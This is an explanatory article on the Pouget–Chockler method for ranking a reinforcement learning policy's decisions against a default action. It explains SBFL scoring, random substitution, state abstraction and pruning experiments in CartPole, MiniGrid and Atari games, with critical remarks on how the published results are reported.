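# Explaining reinforcement learning policies by the few decisions that matter against a default action

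## Policies, default actions and decisions that matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a road. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks one of the available actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that picks an action in each state. A decision is the action the policy takes in one state. A run of a thousand steps contains a thousand decisions, and anyone who wants to understand the policy would, in principle, have to look at all of them.

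A trained policy makes a decision at every step, but in many situations a simple default action chosen by the analyst, such as repeating the previous action, would have done just as well. In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (NeurIPS 2021), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues conjectured that usually only a small part of a policy's decisions achieves anything the default action would not. If this holds for a given policy, a method that finds those decisions would leave the analyst with a manageable number to examine.

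### Return, state value and action value

Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the run. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definitions of two quantities built on the return:

- The state value V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows the policy from there.
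- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that first takes action a in state s, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy afterwards.

The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the gain or loss in expected return from taking action a in state s and then going back to the policy.

In some states, including many in the early table-tennis video game Pong, every action has nearly the same Q. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave a language model instructions for analysing Pong games that include such a case. While the ball travels towards the opponent, the agent can move its racket at random for a few steps, because nothing it does will change the ball's path. A trained network still outputs an action at each of those steps, so an observer may well look for a reason for the racket's movement, though there may not be one.

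*CARL* (2025) found a similar pattern in agents that use a language model to work through a task in separate steps. For each state, it resampled the action from the policy and measured how much the final reward varied. Resampling had almost no effect in over half of the states, but in around 10% the standard deviation of the reward exceeded 0.4. These figures fit the conjecture but do not quite test it, because the replacement actions came from the policy rather than a fixed default. If a policy picks the same action nearly every time, resampling changes almost nothing, even when the reward depends heavily on that action.

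### How a policy can become needlessly complex

The 2020 preprint of the paper, by Pouget, Sun and colleagues under the same title, defines a policy as "needlessly complex" if another, much simpler policy performs as well or nearly as well. It measures the complexity of a run as the fraction of decisions that differ from the default action.

Training can produce a needlessly irregular route when a simpler one brings the same return. Suppose the goal in an open room lies six cells to the right of the start and four cells down. Every shortest route consists of six moves right and four moves down, and all 210 possible orders bring the same return. A training method that compares routes by return alone has no basis for choosing between them, so the choice depends on accidents such as the network's initial weights or the order in which the agent explored the room. If the agent goes right six times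 and then down four times, only the first move, which has nothing to repeat, and the turn depart from the default of "repeat the previous action". On the most irregular routes, nine of the ten decisions depart from it.

Nearly all of that irregularity has no effect on when the agent arrives. Suppose the policy has learned a shortest route from every cell, and an experimenter replaces one of its turns with a repeat of the previous move, so the agent goes one cell further in its old direction. If the goal still lies further in that direction, the agent is still on a shortest route. The policy takes over from the new cell, and the agent arrives on the tenth move as before. The agent overshoots and loses time only if it had already drawn level with the goal.

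Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, observed something like this in a small navigation task. An agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, still wandered at random among several paths after it had learned the task. However, SAC's objective includes a bonus for varying the choice of actions, so it favours irregular behaviour rather than merely tolerating it.

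Saanum and colleagues had to add simplicity to the objective to get regular behaviour. Their agents maximise reward minus α times a complexity penalty, where α sets the weight of simplicity relative to reward. The penalty is low when earlier actions make the next one easy to predict or compress. In the navigation task, these agents took the regular path, alternating up and right. On most of eight simulated movement tasks, an agent that computed the penalty with an ordinary data-compression program learned faster than plain SAC. A second agent, which learned its own predictor of actions, earned only about 75% as much reward as the compression-based one on the tasks with a hopper, a cheetah and a walker. A preference for simple behaviour can therefore speed up learning or reduce reward, as well as decide between equally rewarded policies.

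All this leaves open whether a given task has a simple policy that is also optimal. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that every maze with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions has at least one optimal policy that fits into a decision tree whose depth grows only like log k + 2^d. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the agent's position. In two dimensions, the construction extends the edges of the obstacles into lines and sends the agent from one crossing of these lines to the next. Between crossings, the agent follows instructions of the form "keep taking this action while this condition holds", which is very close to a default of repeating the previous action. The paper also illustrates two optimal policies for the same maze, one of which needs a much deeper tree than the other.

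The proof does not carry over to richer tasks. Mansour and colleagues say it is unknown how much performance an understandable policy gives up in Go, chess and the Atari games (old console games used as a standard test for reinforcement learning). They also measure complexity by the depth of a tree, and a policy with a shallow tree can still depart from a given default fairly often. Beyond mazes, the conjecture has to be tested by experiments that replace decisions and measure the effect on reward.

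### Importance as a loss against the default

The importance of a decision is how much the outcome worsens when the default action replaces it. If the default action d replaces the policy's choice once, in state s, and the policy then continues as usual, the expected return falls by V(s) − Q(s, d), which is the negative of the default action's advantage.

Pouget and colleagues choose a set M of states and have the agent take the default action every time it visits one of them. In all other states, the agent follows the policy. A run as a whole passes or fails a condition, such as "the agent reached its destination" or "the reward was at least 0.8". A decision is important if adding its state to M tends to turn passes into failures. Since there are too many possible sets to test them all, the method estimates importance from many runs with randomly chosen sets.

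Importance in this sense concerns the consequences of a decision. Most tools for explaining neural networks instead address how the network arrived at a decision. A saliency map, for example, scores each part of the input by how strongly a small change to it would change the network's output. It might show that a driving policy braked because of a patch of pixels at the kerb, but not whether braking made any difference to the journey. Pouget and colleagues present their ranking as a complement to such tools, because it identifies the decisions most worth explaining and a saliency map can then help explain them.

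*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) shows that policies can behave identically but differ in their inner workings. The researchers trained 100 networks on the same expert data to drive a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks differed only in their random starting point. The researchers compared the resulting policies exactly, using a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and with what probability. They found that 82 networks behaved identically and always finished the five jobs, yet saliency scores ranked these networks' inputs differently. The second most important input was the fuel level for some, the taxi's horizontal position for others, and its vertical position for still others. An analyst relying on saliency maps would therefore give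 different accounts of policies that drive the taxi in the same way.

Gross and colleagues took five of the 82 identically behaving networks, chosen with differing saliency rankings, and tested them on seven jobs instead of five. One still finished with certainty, one finished with a probability of 0.94, one with 0.176, and two never finished. Two policies that behave identically when left alone could also get different importance rankings, because replacing an action can push the taxi into states that it would never reach by itself, and the model checker's comparison does not cover those states.

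In decision ranking, a pruned policy is the original policy with the default action substituted in all but the top-ranked states. This differs from network pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller. Pruning a policy simplifies its behaviour but leaves its network at full size, and the pruned policy also needs a list of states.

### A corridor with one turn

An L-shaped corridor, one cell wide, shows how much depends on the default action. The agent has to move right six times and then down four times to reach the exit, and the policy makes exactly these ten decisions. A run passes if the agent gets out. Moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is.

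| Default action | Decisions that matter | Number out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous action | The first move and the turn | 2 |
| Always right | The four moves down | 4 |
| Always down | The six moves right | 6 |

If the default is "repeat the previous action", the policy has to supply the first move, because there is no earlier action to repeat, and the turn, because an agent that keeps repeating "right" at the corner pushes against the wall forever. The other eight decisions continue what the agent was already doing. If the default is "always right", it handles the whole horizontal stretch but fails at every cell in the vertical stretch. "Always down" fails at each of the six horizontal moves.

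All three rows have the same policy, corridor and pass condition, yet the second move to the right is important in the last row and worthless in the other two. Asking which of a policy's decisions are important therefore makes no sense without naming the default, and a statement such as "only 20% of the decisions matter" is as much about the default as about the policy.

A decision that coincides with the default has zero importance by definition, even if a great deal depends on it. For example, an agent that always stepped left instead of making the third move to the right would go back and forth between two cells and never get out. This makes the state a critical state, one in which the choice of action strongly affects the expected outcome. Yet the decision is unimportant against "repeat the previous action", because the default is also to move right. An analyst who wants to know where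 the policy could go badly wrong needs a measure that takes all the available actions into account, not just the default.

The loss also depends on whether the default replaces the policy's action once or every time. Suppose the exit gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. At the corner four moves remain, so the state value is 0.9³, or 0.729. If the agent pushes against the wall once and then follows the policy, it gets out one step later, and the expected return is 0.9⁴, about 0.656, a loss of 0.073. If the default applies whenever the agent is at the corner, it never leaves, and the loss is the full 0.729, ten times as much.

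Pouget and colleagues let the user choose the default action. In their car example, the pass condition is "there was no crash" and the default is "continue driving forwards", so the ranking shows which decisions did most to prevent or cause a crash, compared with going straight on. They suggest using a random action when there is no natural default. The default can also be a complete policy, which would turn the ranking into a comparison between two policies.

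In their experiments, the choice of default action affected how many states a pruned policy had to keep. In CartPole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, the pruned policy regained half of the original performance with 6% of the ranked states kept when the default was to repeat the previous action, but needed 37% when the default was a random action. Random actions were generally the worse default, but in the Atari game Phoenix they required only 10% of the states, compared with 20% for repeating the previous action.

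### What a black-box method needs

A black-box method runs the policy and observes its actions and outcomes without reading its internals. Pouget and colleagues use a black-box method, so it works for a neural network, a hand-written program or anything else that maps states to actions. It needs no training data or retraining. This makes it convenient for outside analysts, who may not have access to a network's weights.

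The method needs to run the policy many times and override its actions along the way. In practice this requires a simulator, because making a real car "continue driving forwards" at random moments could cause a crash. The analyst also has to supply a default action, a pass condition and, in all but the smallest environments, a state abstraction, which is a function that merges similar states so that the method can count them together. Without one, hardly any screen of a video game would occur twice, so the method would have almost no repeated states to count.

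The computation required depends mainly on the number of runs. The experiments used 5,000 runs each for CartPole and MiniGrid, a small grid world in which the agent must find a gap in a wall. For the Atari games, the paper's appendix gives 1,000 in one place and 500 in another. Computing a ranking on a machine with one graphics processor took just under ten minutes for CartPole and about 21 to 36 minutes for each Atari game. Training a policy usually takes far more runs than computing a ranking.

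### Counting states and counting steps

There are two ways to report how much of the original policy a pruned policy keeps. The share of states kept is the percentage of ranked states in which the pruned policy still follows the original. The share of steps kept is the percentage of steps in a run at which the pruned policy follows the original. In the corridor, the two percentages are equal because the agent passes through each cell once. Keeping the first move and the turn keeps 20% of the states and 20% of the steps.

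The share of states a pruned policy keeps can differ from the share of steps it keeps when the agent visits some states more often than others. Suppose there are 100 ranked states and the agent spends 150 steps of a 200-step run in the same ten. A pruned policy that keeps those ten states keeps 10% of the states and 75% of the steps. If it instead keeps 50 rarely visited states that account for 20 steps in total, it keeps 50% of the states but only 10% of the steps.

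Gaps of this size occur in practice. Pouget and colleagues report that in the Atari game Demon Attack, a pruned policy regained half of the original performance with 20% of the states kept, but it followed the original policy at 95% of its steps and so rarely took the default action. In James Bond, also an Atari game, keeping 20% of the states meant following the original policy at only 28% of the steps. In the preprint's CartPole results, the share of steps was slightly lower than the share of states, as the pruned policy kept 32% of the states and 24% of the steps to regain 90% of performance.

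The share of states also depends on how the abstraction divides the game into states. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a general-purpose abstraction shrinks the screen to 18 by 14 pixels. With this abstraction, the pruned policy kept the original policy's actions in 10% of states and 54% of steps to reach half of the original performance. With an abstraction that records only the positions of the ball and the paddle, the figures were 40% and 41%. The second pruned policy looks four times as complicated when measured by states, even though it used the default action in more of its steps.

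The share of states indicates how much of the ranked list an analyst would have to go through, and the share of steps indicates how much of the visible behaviour the default action accounts for. The share of steps is also the relevant figure for saving computing time by calling a computationally demanding network less often, although checking at each step whether the current state is on the list takes back some of the time saved. Nobody can set the share of steps in advance, because replacing actions changes the course and length of the run. Pouget and colleagues instead fix the share of states, run the pruned policy and count the steps afterwards.

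## Ranking decisions by random substitution and pass or fail counts

Building a pruned policy requires a ranked list of states. Pouget and colleagues rank the states with spectrum-based fault localisation (SBFL), a software-testing technique that scores the parts of a program by how often they run in failing and in passing tests. Programmers use the scores to decide where to look for a bug. When the technique is applied to a policy, it scores states instead of program parts, and the analyst introduces faults by replacing the policy's action with the default.

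### How SBFL looks for bugs

SBFL starts from a faulty program and a suite of tests, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. The tool runs every test and records whether it passed and which statements of the program it executed. The record of executed statements is the "spectrum" in the name. For each statement, the tool then computes four counts:

- ef, the number of failing tests that executed the statement
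- ep, the number of passing tests that executed it
- nf, the number of failing tests that did not execute it
- np, the number of passing tests that did not execute it

A formula turns these counts into a suspiciousness score, and the programmer examines the statements in order from highest score to lowest. FauxPy, a tool for Python programs, prints a table of lines and scores for each formula it supports.

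Suppose a program fails three of its ten tests. The line that reads the input runs in all ten. Another line, inside a seldom-used branch, runs in all three failing tests but in only one of the seven passing tests. Both lines ran in every failing test, so we need the passing tests to see that the branch line is more closely associated with failure. *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore describes both outcomes as crucial to the analysis.

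Pouget and colleagues use four formulas. The last two columns give the scores of the two lines in the example.

| Measure | Formula | Branch line | Input line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | ef / √((ef + nf) × (ef + ep)) | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Tarantula | (ef/(ef + nf)) / (ef/(ef + nf) + ep/(ep + np)) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Zoltar | ef / (ef + nf + ep + 10,000 × nf × ep / ef) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wong-II | ef − ep | 2 | −4 |

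Ochiai multiplies the share of failing tests that executed the line by the share of failures among the tests that executed the line, then takes the square root. Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that executed the line with the share of passing tests that did, and gives 0.5 when the two are equal. Zoltar heavily penalizes any line that some failing tests skipped and some passing tests executed. This makes sense for a program with a single bug, because every failing test must then have executed the faulty line. Wong-II subtracts the number of passing tests that executed the line from the number of failing tests that did.

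The choice of formula may not matter much. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, re-examined ten published claims that one technique beats another. Seven of the claims held up on 3,242 artificial bugs, but none did on 323 real ones, where Ochiai and Tarantula performed about equally well. When the researchers also varied the other design choices, the formula was one of the least important. Pouget and colleagues compute all four scores and, when they test the rankings, report whichever does best at each point. An analyst with a new policy therefore has to try all four rankings.

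### DeepCover: from statements to pixels

SBFL depends heavily on a test suite that explores many different paths through the program, as *Improving LLM-Based Fault Localization with External Memory and Project Context* (2025) points out. For a neural network, a computer can generate the tests by randomly changing an input. Sun, Chockler and colleagues did this for networks that label images in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (2019). Three of the four authors later wrote *Ranking Policy Decisions* with Pouget.

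Their tool, DeepCover, looks for the pixels that lead a network to give an image a certain label. It covers a random selection of pixels with the background colour and runs the network again. The altered image counts as a pass if the label stays the same and as a failure if it changes. After 2,000 altered images, DeepCover has four counts for every pixel and ranks the pixels with the same four formulas. It then builds the explanation by adding pixels to a blank image, starting with the highest-ranked, until the network gives the original label again.

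DeepCover reached 76.7% accuracy on images with known right answers, about 6% better than the next-best tool. The test shows that the counts can identify what matters to a network without access to its internals, at least for images.

Replacing one of a policy's actions changes which states the agent visits in the rest of the run. This complication does not arise with images, because covering one pixel does not affect whether another pixel is part of the test.

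### Generating and counting the runs

Each run for the ranking is a mutant execution, one in which the default action replaces the policy's action in a random set of states. Drawing these sets in advance would waste most of the effort on states that the agent never reaches, so Pouget and colleagues build each set while the run is under way:

1. The program starts a run with no substitutions.
2. At each step, it applies the state abstraction. If the abstract state is new in this run, the program decides at random whether to substitute there. The probability of a substitution is the mutation rate, μ.
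3. The agent takes the default action if the program chose to substitute, and the policy's action otherwise. Whenever the same abstract state comes up again in the run, the program sticks to its earlier choice.
4. At the end, the program checks the pass condition and marks the run as a pass or a failure.
5. Each state that the run visited gains one count in one of four categories: policy's action and pass, policy's action and failure, default and pass, or default and failure. States that the run did not visit gain nothing.
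6. After the last run, the program computes a score for each state and sorts the states from highest to lowest.

Suppose the default in the corridor is "repeat the previous action" and μ is 0.2. There is no action to repeat at the first step, so assume the default leaves the agent standing still. The table gives the expected counts for four of the ten cells after 1,000 runs.

| Cell | Default, pass | Default, failure | Policy, pass | Policy, failure |
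|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 200 | 640 | 160 |
| Second cell | 128 | 32 | 512 | 128 |
| Corner | 0 | 160 | 640 | 0 |
| First cell below the corner | 128 | 0 | 512 | 0 |

In 200 runs the agent never leaves the start. Of the other 800, 160 end with the agent stuck at the corner and 640 reach the exit. Substitutions in the remaining cells make no difference because the default action is the same as the policy's there.

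This result depends on the program keeping its earlier choice when the agent returns to a state. If the program chose again on each visit, it would soon use the policy's action at the corner, the agent would get out, and the decision to turn would look almost worthless. When the default is a random action, the program likewise draws one action for each state and repeats it on every later visit in that run.

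### The five settings

Besides the default action, the pass condition and the state abstraction, the analyst has to choose the number of runs and the mutation rate. Pouget and colleagues used these values in their main experiments:

| Setting | MiniGrid | CartPole | Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 or 1,000 |
| Pass condition | Reward of at least 0.8 | Reward of at least 200 | A threshold for each game, from 0 to 910 |
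| Default action | Repeat the previous action | Repeat the previous action | Repeat the previous action |
| Mutation rate μ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| State abstraction | None | Rounded values without their signs | 18 × 14 grey pixels |

The pass conditions can be stricter than they look. In MiniGrid, the reward for reaching the goal falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0.1 at step 322. An agent must therefore arrive within about 71 steps to earn 0.8, and it fails if it arrives later. In CartPole, the agent earns 1 per step and a run lasts at most 200 steps, so a run fails if the pole falls even once.

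The suite works best with roughly as many failures as passes. If every run passes, ef and nf are zero for every state, which leaves no way to tell the states apart. If only ten runs in a thousand fail, the ranking of thousands of states depends on those ten. The same problem arises in reverse when nearly every run fails.

The mutation rate μ strongly affects this balance. If a policy has k indispensable decisions, a run passes only if the program leaves all of them unchanged, which has a probability of (1 − μ)^k. With μ at 0.2, this is 64% for two such decisions, 11% for ten and about 1% for twenty. In the corridor, the default "always down" makes six decisions indispensable, so only 26% of the runs would pass. If the rate is too low, however, the program rarely tries the default in any given state.

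DeepCover adjusts its equivalent of μ automatically, covering fewer pixels after each failure and more after each pass. Pouget and colleagues set μ by hand, though they say a search program could do it. In most environments they also moved the reward threshold, lowering it when too many runs failed. This is convenient, but it changes what the ranking measures. A decision important for earning 100 points may be irrelevant to earning 10, and the analyst may have picked the lower target only because it gave a better balance of passes and failures.

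Some of the published thresholds seem inconsistent with the aim of balancing passes and fails. The appendix lists a threshold of 0 for 14 of the 23 Atari games, including Space Invaders, and according to the main text, a run passes if it earns more than the threshold. Random play averages 164.5 points in Space Invaders over the 600 steps the researchers allowed, so hardly any run should fail, unless the appendix gives the thresholds on another scale.

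### Which action counts as "executed"

To use the four formulas on a policy, the analyst has to decide what corresponds to an executed statement. Pouget and colleagues define e as the runs in which the agent took the policy's action in the state and n as the runs in which it took the default. McNamee and Chockler (2021) give the same definition in *Causal policy ranking* when they compare SBFL with a causal method. DeepCover similarly uses e for the images in which the pixel remained visible.

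Two invented states illustrate the consequences of this definition. The agent visited each in 100 runs, taking the policy's action in 80 and the default action in 20.

| State | Policy, pass | Policy, failure | Default, pass | Default, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| B | 58 | 22 | 14 | 6 |

A good ranking should put state A ahead of state B because the choice of action matters more there. In state A, 87.5% of the runs pass with the policy's action, but only 10% pass with the default. In state B, the pass rate is 72.5% with the policy's action and 70% with the default.

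If "executed" means that the agent took the policy's action, then ef is 10 for state A and 22 for state B. In both states 28 runs failed and 80 used the policy's action, so Ochiai gives 10/√(28 × 80), or 0.21, for A and 22/√(28 × 80), or 0.46, for B. This puts B first. If "executed" means that the agent took the default, then ef is 18 for A and 6 for B, and the scores are 18/√(28 × 20), or 0.76, and 6/√(28 × 20), or 0.25. The other three formulas reverse in the same way:

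| Measure | A, policy as "executed" | B, policy as "executed" | A, default as "executed" | B, default as "executed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Tarantula | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Zoltar | 0.000008 | 0.00014 | 0.0016 | 0.000012 |
| Wong-II | −60 | −36 | 16 | −8 |

The reversal occurs because programs and policies fail for different reasons. A faulty statement causes failures when it runs, so it makes sense to give high scores to statements that run in failing tests. In a mutant execution, the default action causes the failures, so it corresponds to the faulty statement. Another remedy is to keep the printed meaning of "executed" and swap passes with failures, so that the formula gives higher scores to decisions associated with success. Ochiai then gives 0.92 for A and 0.76 for B.

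This follows from the printed definitions and does not mean that the experiments used an inverted ranking. An inverted ranking would keep the least important decisions and should do worse than a random one, but the pruned policies in the paper did better than random. The paper's CartPole illustration also shows the highest scores where the pole is close to falling, as a correct ranking should. However, anyone implementing the method from the text alone should count the default action as "executed". The scores in the rest of this section are computed this way.

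### What random substitution adds

In software, a high SBFL score shows only that a statement and a failure tend to occur together. A line that prints an error message may run in every failing test and no passing one, which gives it a perfect score even though the message is a consequence of a bug somewhere else. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026), which Chockler also co-wrote, describes SBFL as "fundamentally associational" for this reason.

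The counts for a policy are more reliable because the program assigns the default at random. When the agent first reaches state A in a run, nothing earlier in the run affects whether the program will substitute there. Up to that moment, the runs that get the default in A and the runs that get the policy's action are therefore alike apart from chance, like the two groups in a medical trial. Any systematic difference in how often they pass afterwards is an effect of the substitution. The comparison is fair only if it leaves out the runs that never reached A, as the counting rule does.

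The effect measured is that of using the default on every visit to the state for the rest of the run. In the example, the estimated loss is 77.5 percentage points for A and 2.5 for B. These estimates are rough because each state has only 20 default runs. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 8 points for A and 11 for B, so B's loss could easily be zero.

None of the four formulas gives this loss. An Ochiai score of 0.25 for B does not mean that the decision accounts for a quarter of any quantity, and it does not show that the true effect may be zero. An analyst who wants to know how much a decision matters can calculate the two pass rates and the standard error from the same counts.

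The estimated loss also averages over substitutions elsewhere in the run. In the corridor, replacing either the first move or the turn makes the run fail. But the loss is 100 percentage points at the corner and only 80 at the start, because a fifth of the agents that leave the start properly get stuck at the corner later. The Ochiai score is 1.00 for the corner and 0.75 for the start. Failures unrelated to the first move lower its score, and a longer run with more decisions that would cause failure if replaced would lower it further.

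Replacing many decisions in the same run does help when one decision can make up for another. Suppose a policy brakes a car at two points before an obstacle, and braking at either point would be enough to avoid a crash. Replacing only one braking decision at a time with the default, "drive on", never causes a crash, so both decisions appear not to matter. With random substitution at a μ of 0.2, the first decision is replaced in about 200 of 1,000 runs. In about 40 of those, the second is replaced too and the car crashes. None of the other 800 runs ends in a crash. Both decisions therefore receive some credit, but their separate scores do not show that each backs up the other.

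Navaratnarajah and colleagues handle such combinations in program code. They search for the smallest set of changes that alters a test's result and give each change in the set a responsibility of 1 divided by the size of the set. Each of the two braking decisions would get one half. On a collection of real Java bugs, their tool scored 16% higher than the best earlier methods that change the code, measured by how near the top of the list the faulty code appeared. The number of possible sets doubles with every additional piece of code, so the search takes much more computation than counting, and the tool only approximates it.

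### What distorts the ranking

States that the agent seldom visits can receive extreme scores by accident. Suppose the agent reaches a state in only one run, takes the default there, and the run fails for an unrelated reason. Ochiai gives this state a perfect score of 1/√(1 × 1) = 1, ranking it above state A, which has 100 runs of evidence. Zoltar also gives it 1. Wong-II is less sensitive to such accidents, since it gives the state 1 and A 16, but it favours states simply because many runs visit them. Requiring a minimum number of default runs before a state can enter the list would remove the worst cases, but it would also exclude rare emergencies, which may be among the decisions an analyst most wants to see.

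States that no run visited receive the lowest possible score. The bottom of the list therefore mixes untested decisions with decisions that many runs have shown to be unimportant. In the Atari game Boxing, three quarters of the states that the pruned policies later reached had not appeared in any ranking run.

Merging states more aggressively makes each one appear more often, but the merged states may need different treatment. The general-purpose Atari abstraction reduces the screen to 252 pixels in nine shades of grey, which still allows about 10^240 different pictures. A thousand runs of 600 steps can visit at most 600,000 of them, so distinguishing screens finely leaves most states with very few counts.

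CartPole has the opposite problem. The published abstraction rounds the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole, then drops the sign of each number. The stated reason is that the task is symmetrical, so a pole falling to the left is equivalent to one falling to the right. But dropping each sign separately also merges states that are not mirror images. A pole that leans to the right and is falling gets the same abstract state as one that leans equally far to the right and is swinging back up. The default action may be disastrous in one case and harmless in the other, and the score blends the two. Merging also makes a single random choice govern more of the run, because the program has to treat all the merged states alike.

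The pass condition records only whether a run reached the threshold. In Road Runner, the original policy averages 30,020 points in 600 steps, but a run passes at 600 points. A decision that raises the score from 15,000 to 30,000 does not affect whether the run passes, so it gets no importance in the ranking. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking misses decisions that become relevant only after the agent has reached the threshold. They expect this to be uncommon because whatever helps an agent reach a moderate reward usually helps it reach a high one. A higher threshold would shift the ranking toward later decisions, but it would also produce more failures and upset the balance between passes and failures. An analyst could instead compute rankings for several thresholds and see which decisions move up.

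Earlier substitutions also affect which states the counts cover and the circumstances in which the agent reaches them. In the corridor, the agent reaches the cells below the corner only in runs that go on to pass, so these cells have no failures and the Ochiai formula divides zero by zero. In other environments, substitutions lead the agent into situations it would never reach by itself. Pouget and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the ranking then includes states that are unfamiliar to the policy and where its behaviour is hard to predict.

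This is more of a drawback for an analyst who wants to understand the policy's normal behaviour. In the CartPole experiments, the program substituted the default in 40% of newly met states, so the scores describe a policy whose actions are often replaced. A decision to catch a pole that is about to fall may rank very high even though the undisturbed policy never lets the pole lean that far. Lowering μ brings the runs closer to normal but leaves less evidence about each state. If 1,000 runs visit a state, about 20 of them take the default there at a μ of 0.02, compared with 200 at 0.2.

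## How many decisions could be replaced in pruning experiments

There is no known correct ranking of a trained policy's decisions to compare against. Computing one exactly would require testing every combination of kept and replaced decisions, and even twenty states allow more than a million combinations. Pouget and colleagues therefore test their rankings indirectly, by building pruned policies from the top-ranked decisions in each list and measuring the reward these policies earn.

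### Pruning as a test of a ranking

The test begins with an agent that takes the default action everywhere. The researchers then restore the original policy's decisions in a growing share of the ranked states, starting from the top, and measure the average reward at each stage. If the ranking is good, restoring a small share of the decisions should recover most of the reward.

In the corridor with the default "repeat the previous action", a correct ranking puts the first move and the turn at the top, so the agent gets out with 20% of the states kept. With a random ranking, the agent gets out only once both of these states are kept. The later of the two is at position 7.3 out of ten on average, so a random ranking needs about 73% of the states. The gap between 20% and 73% indicates how informative the correct ranking is.

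If the pruned policy still earns the reward, the decisions that were replaced weren't needed to earn it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the policy may need most of its decisions or the ranking may have put the wrong ones at the top.

Even accurate scores can produce a bad pruned policy, because the program scores each decision alongside others that pruning replaces. In the ranking runs for the Atari games, the program left about 80% of newly met states to the policy. A pruned policy that keeps only 20% of the states replaces most of the decisions that were in place during scoring. For example, the car's two braking decisions both get modest scores because each can make up for the loss of the other, but a pruned policy that drops both will crash.

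### Environments, baselines and targets

Pouget and colleagues ran the test in MiniGrid, CartPole and 23 Atari games, using policies trained with other people's code. The Atari policies came from Atari Zoo, a package of trained networks from Uber. To save computing time, they stopped every Atari run after 600 steps, so the results cover only the opening of longer games. They averaged each pruned policy's reward over 100 runs in MiniGrid and CartPole and over 50 in the Atari games.

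They compared the SBFL rankings with two baselines. One orders states randomly, and the other ranks them by visit frequency, the number of ranking runs in which the agent visited the state. Like SBFL, both baselines rank only states that appeared in the ranking runs.

The tables list the smallest share of states and of steps with which a pruned policy regained 90% or 50% of the original performance. In MiniGrid and CartPole, this is simply a percentage of the original reward. For Atari games, random play counts as 0% and the original policy as 100%:

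recovered performance = 100 × (pruned reward − random reward) / (original reward − random reward)

The 50% target can be lenient. In Pong, the original policy was 6.7 points ahead on average after its 600 steps, and random play was 13.1 points behind. A pruned policy therefore regains half of the performance even if it loses by 3.2 points, but it must win by about 4.7 to regain 90%. In Demon Attack, the original policy earned 133.5 points and random play 91, so the range from 0% to 100% is 42.5 points.

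The appendix also lists rewards for Asteroids and Tennis, but the pruning tables omit both games. In Asteroids, the trained policy earned 301 points and random play earned 564. The formula for recovered performance makes no sense when random play outscores the trained policy, because a pruned policy could then get a higher result by playing worse.

### Results at 90% of the original performance

The table gives results for six environments, with "repeat the previous action" as the default. Lower percentages mean the default replaced more of the policy.

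| Environment | States kept, SBFL | States kept, random order | Steps kept, SBFL | Steps kept, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

CartPole gives the conjecture its best support. To regain 90% of the reward, the agent has to keep the pole up for an average of 180 steps, and the original policy chose the action at only about 40 of them. At the other steps, the agent pushed the cart in the same direction as at the previous step. With random pruning, the agent needed the original policy at three times as many steps.

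Fewer decisions could be replaced in MiniGrid, though the ranking looks plausible. Pouget and colleagues coloured each position on the agent's path by its Tarantula score, and the places where the agent had to turn generally scored higher than those where it walked straight on, the same pattern as in the corridor.

The Atari results are much weaker. In six of the 23 games (Alien, Bank Heist, Boxing, Chopper Command, Road Runner and Yars' Revenge), no pruned policy regained 90% of the original policy's performance, and in Alien and Boxing none reached 50%. In 13 of the other 17 games, the original policy still chose the action at 84% or more of the steps. The four exceptions were Krull, Pong, Breakout and James Bond. Across the 17 games, the original policy was kept in a median of 40% of states but still chose the action at a median of 91% of steps.

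The preprint's abstract says that in some cases less than half of the decisions contribute to the reward. Measured by steps, this is true of CartPole, Krull and Pong, and of Breakout with a specially written abstraction. The 2021 paper puts the figure at less than 40% of the original decisions, and as low as 20% in some cases. These percentages are shares of states in CartPole and seven Atari games. Measured by steps, only CartPole and Krull are below 40%, and the Krull figure has a margin of 21 points either way. A reader who takes "decisions" to mean the actions an agent takes during a run would think the results for the other games were much better than they are.

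However, a pruned policy can follow the original at most steps even if few decisions matter, because a kept action may be the same as the default. In StarGunner, the pruned policy took the default at only about six of 600 steps, but the original policy may have been repeating its previous action at many of the other 594 or so, which still count as kept. In the corridor, a pruned policy that keeps all ten cells follows the original at 100% of the steps, though eight of its ten moves match the default. The tables do not show how many of the kept decisions differ from the default, although the preprint defines complexity by that number.

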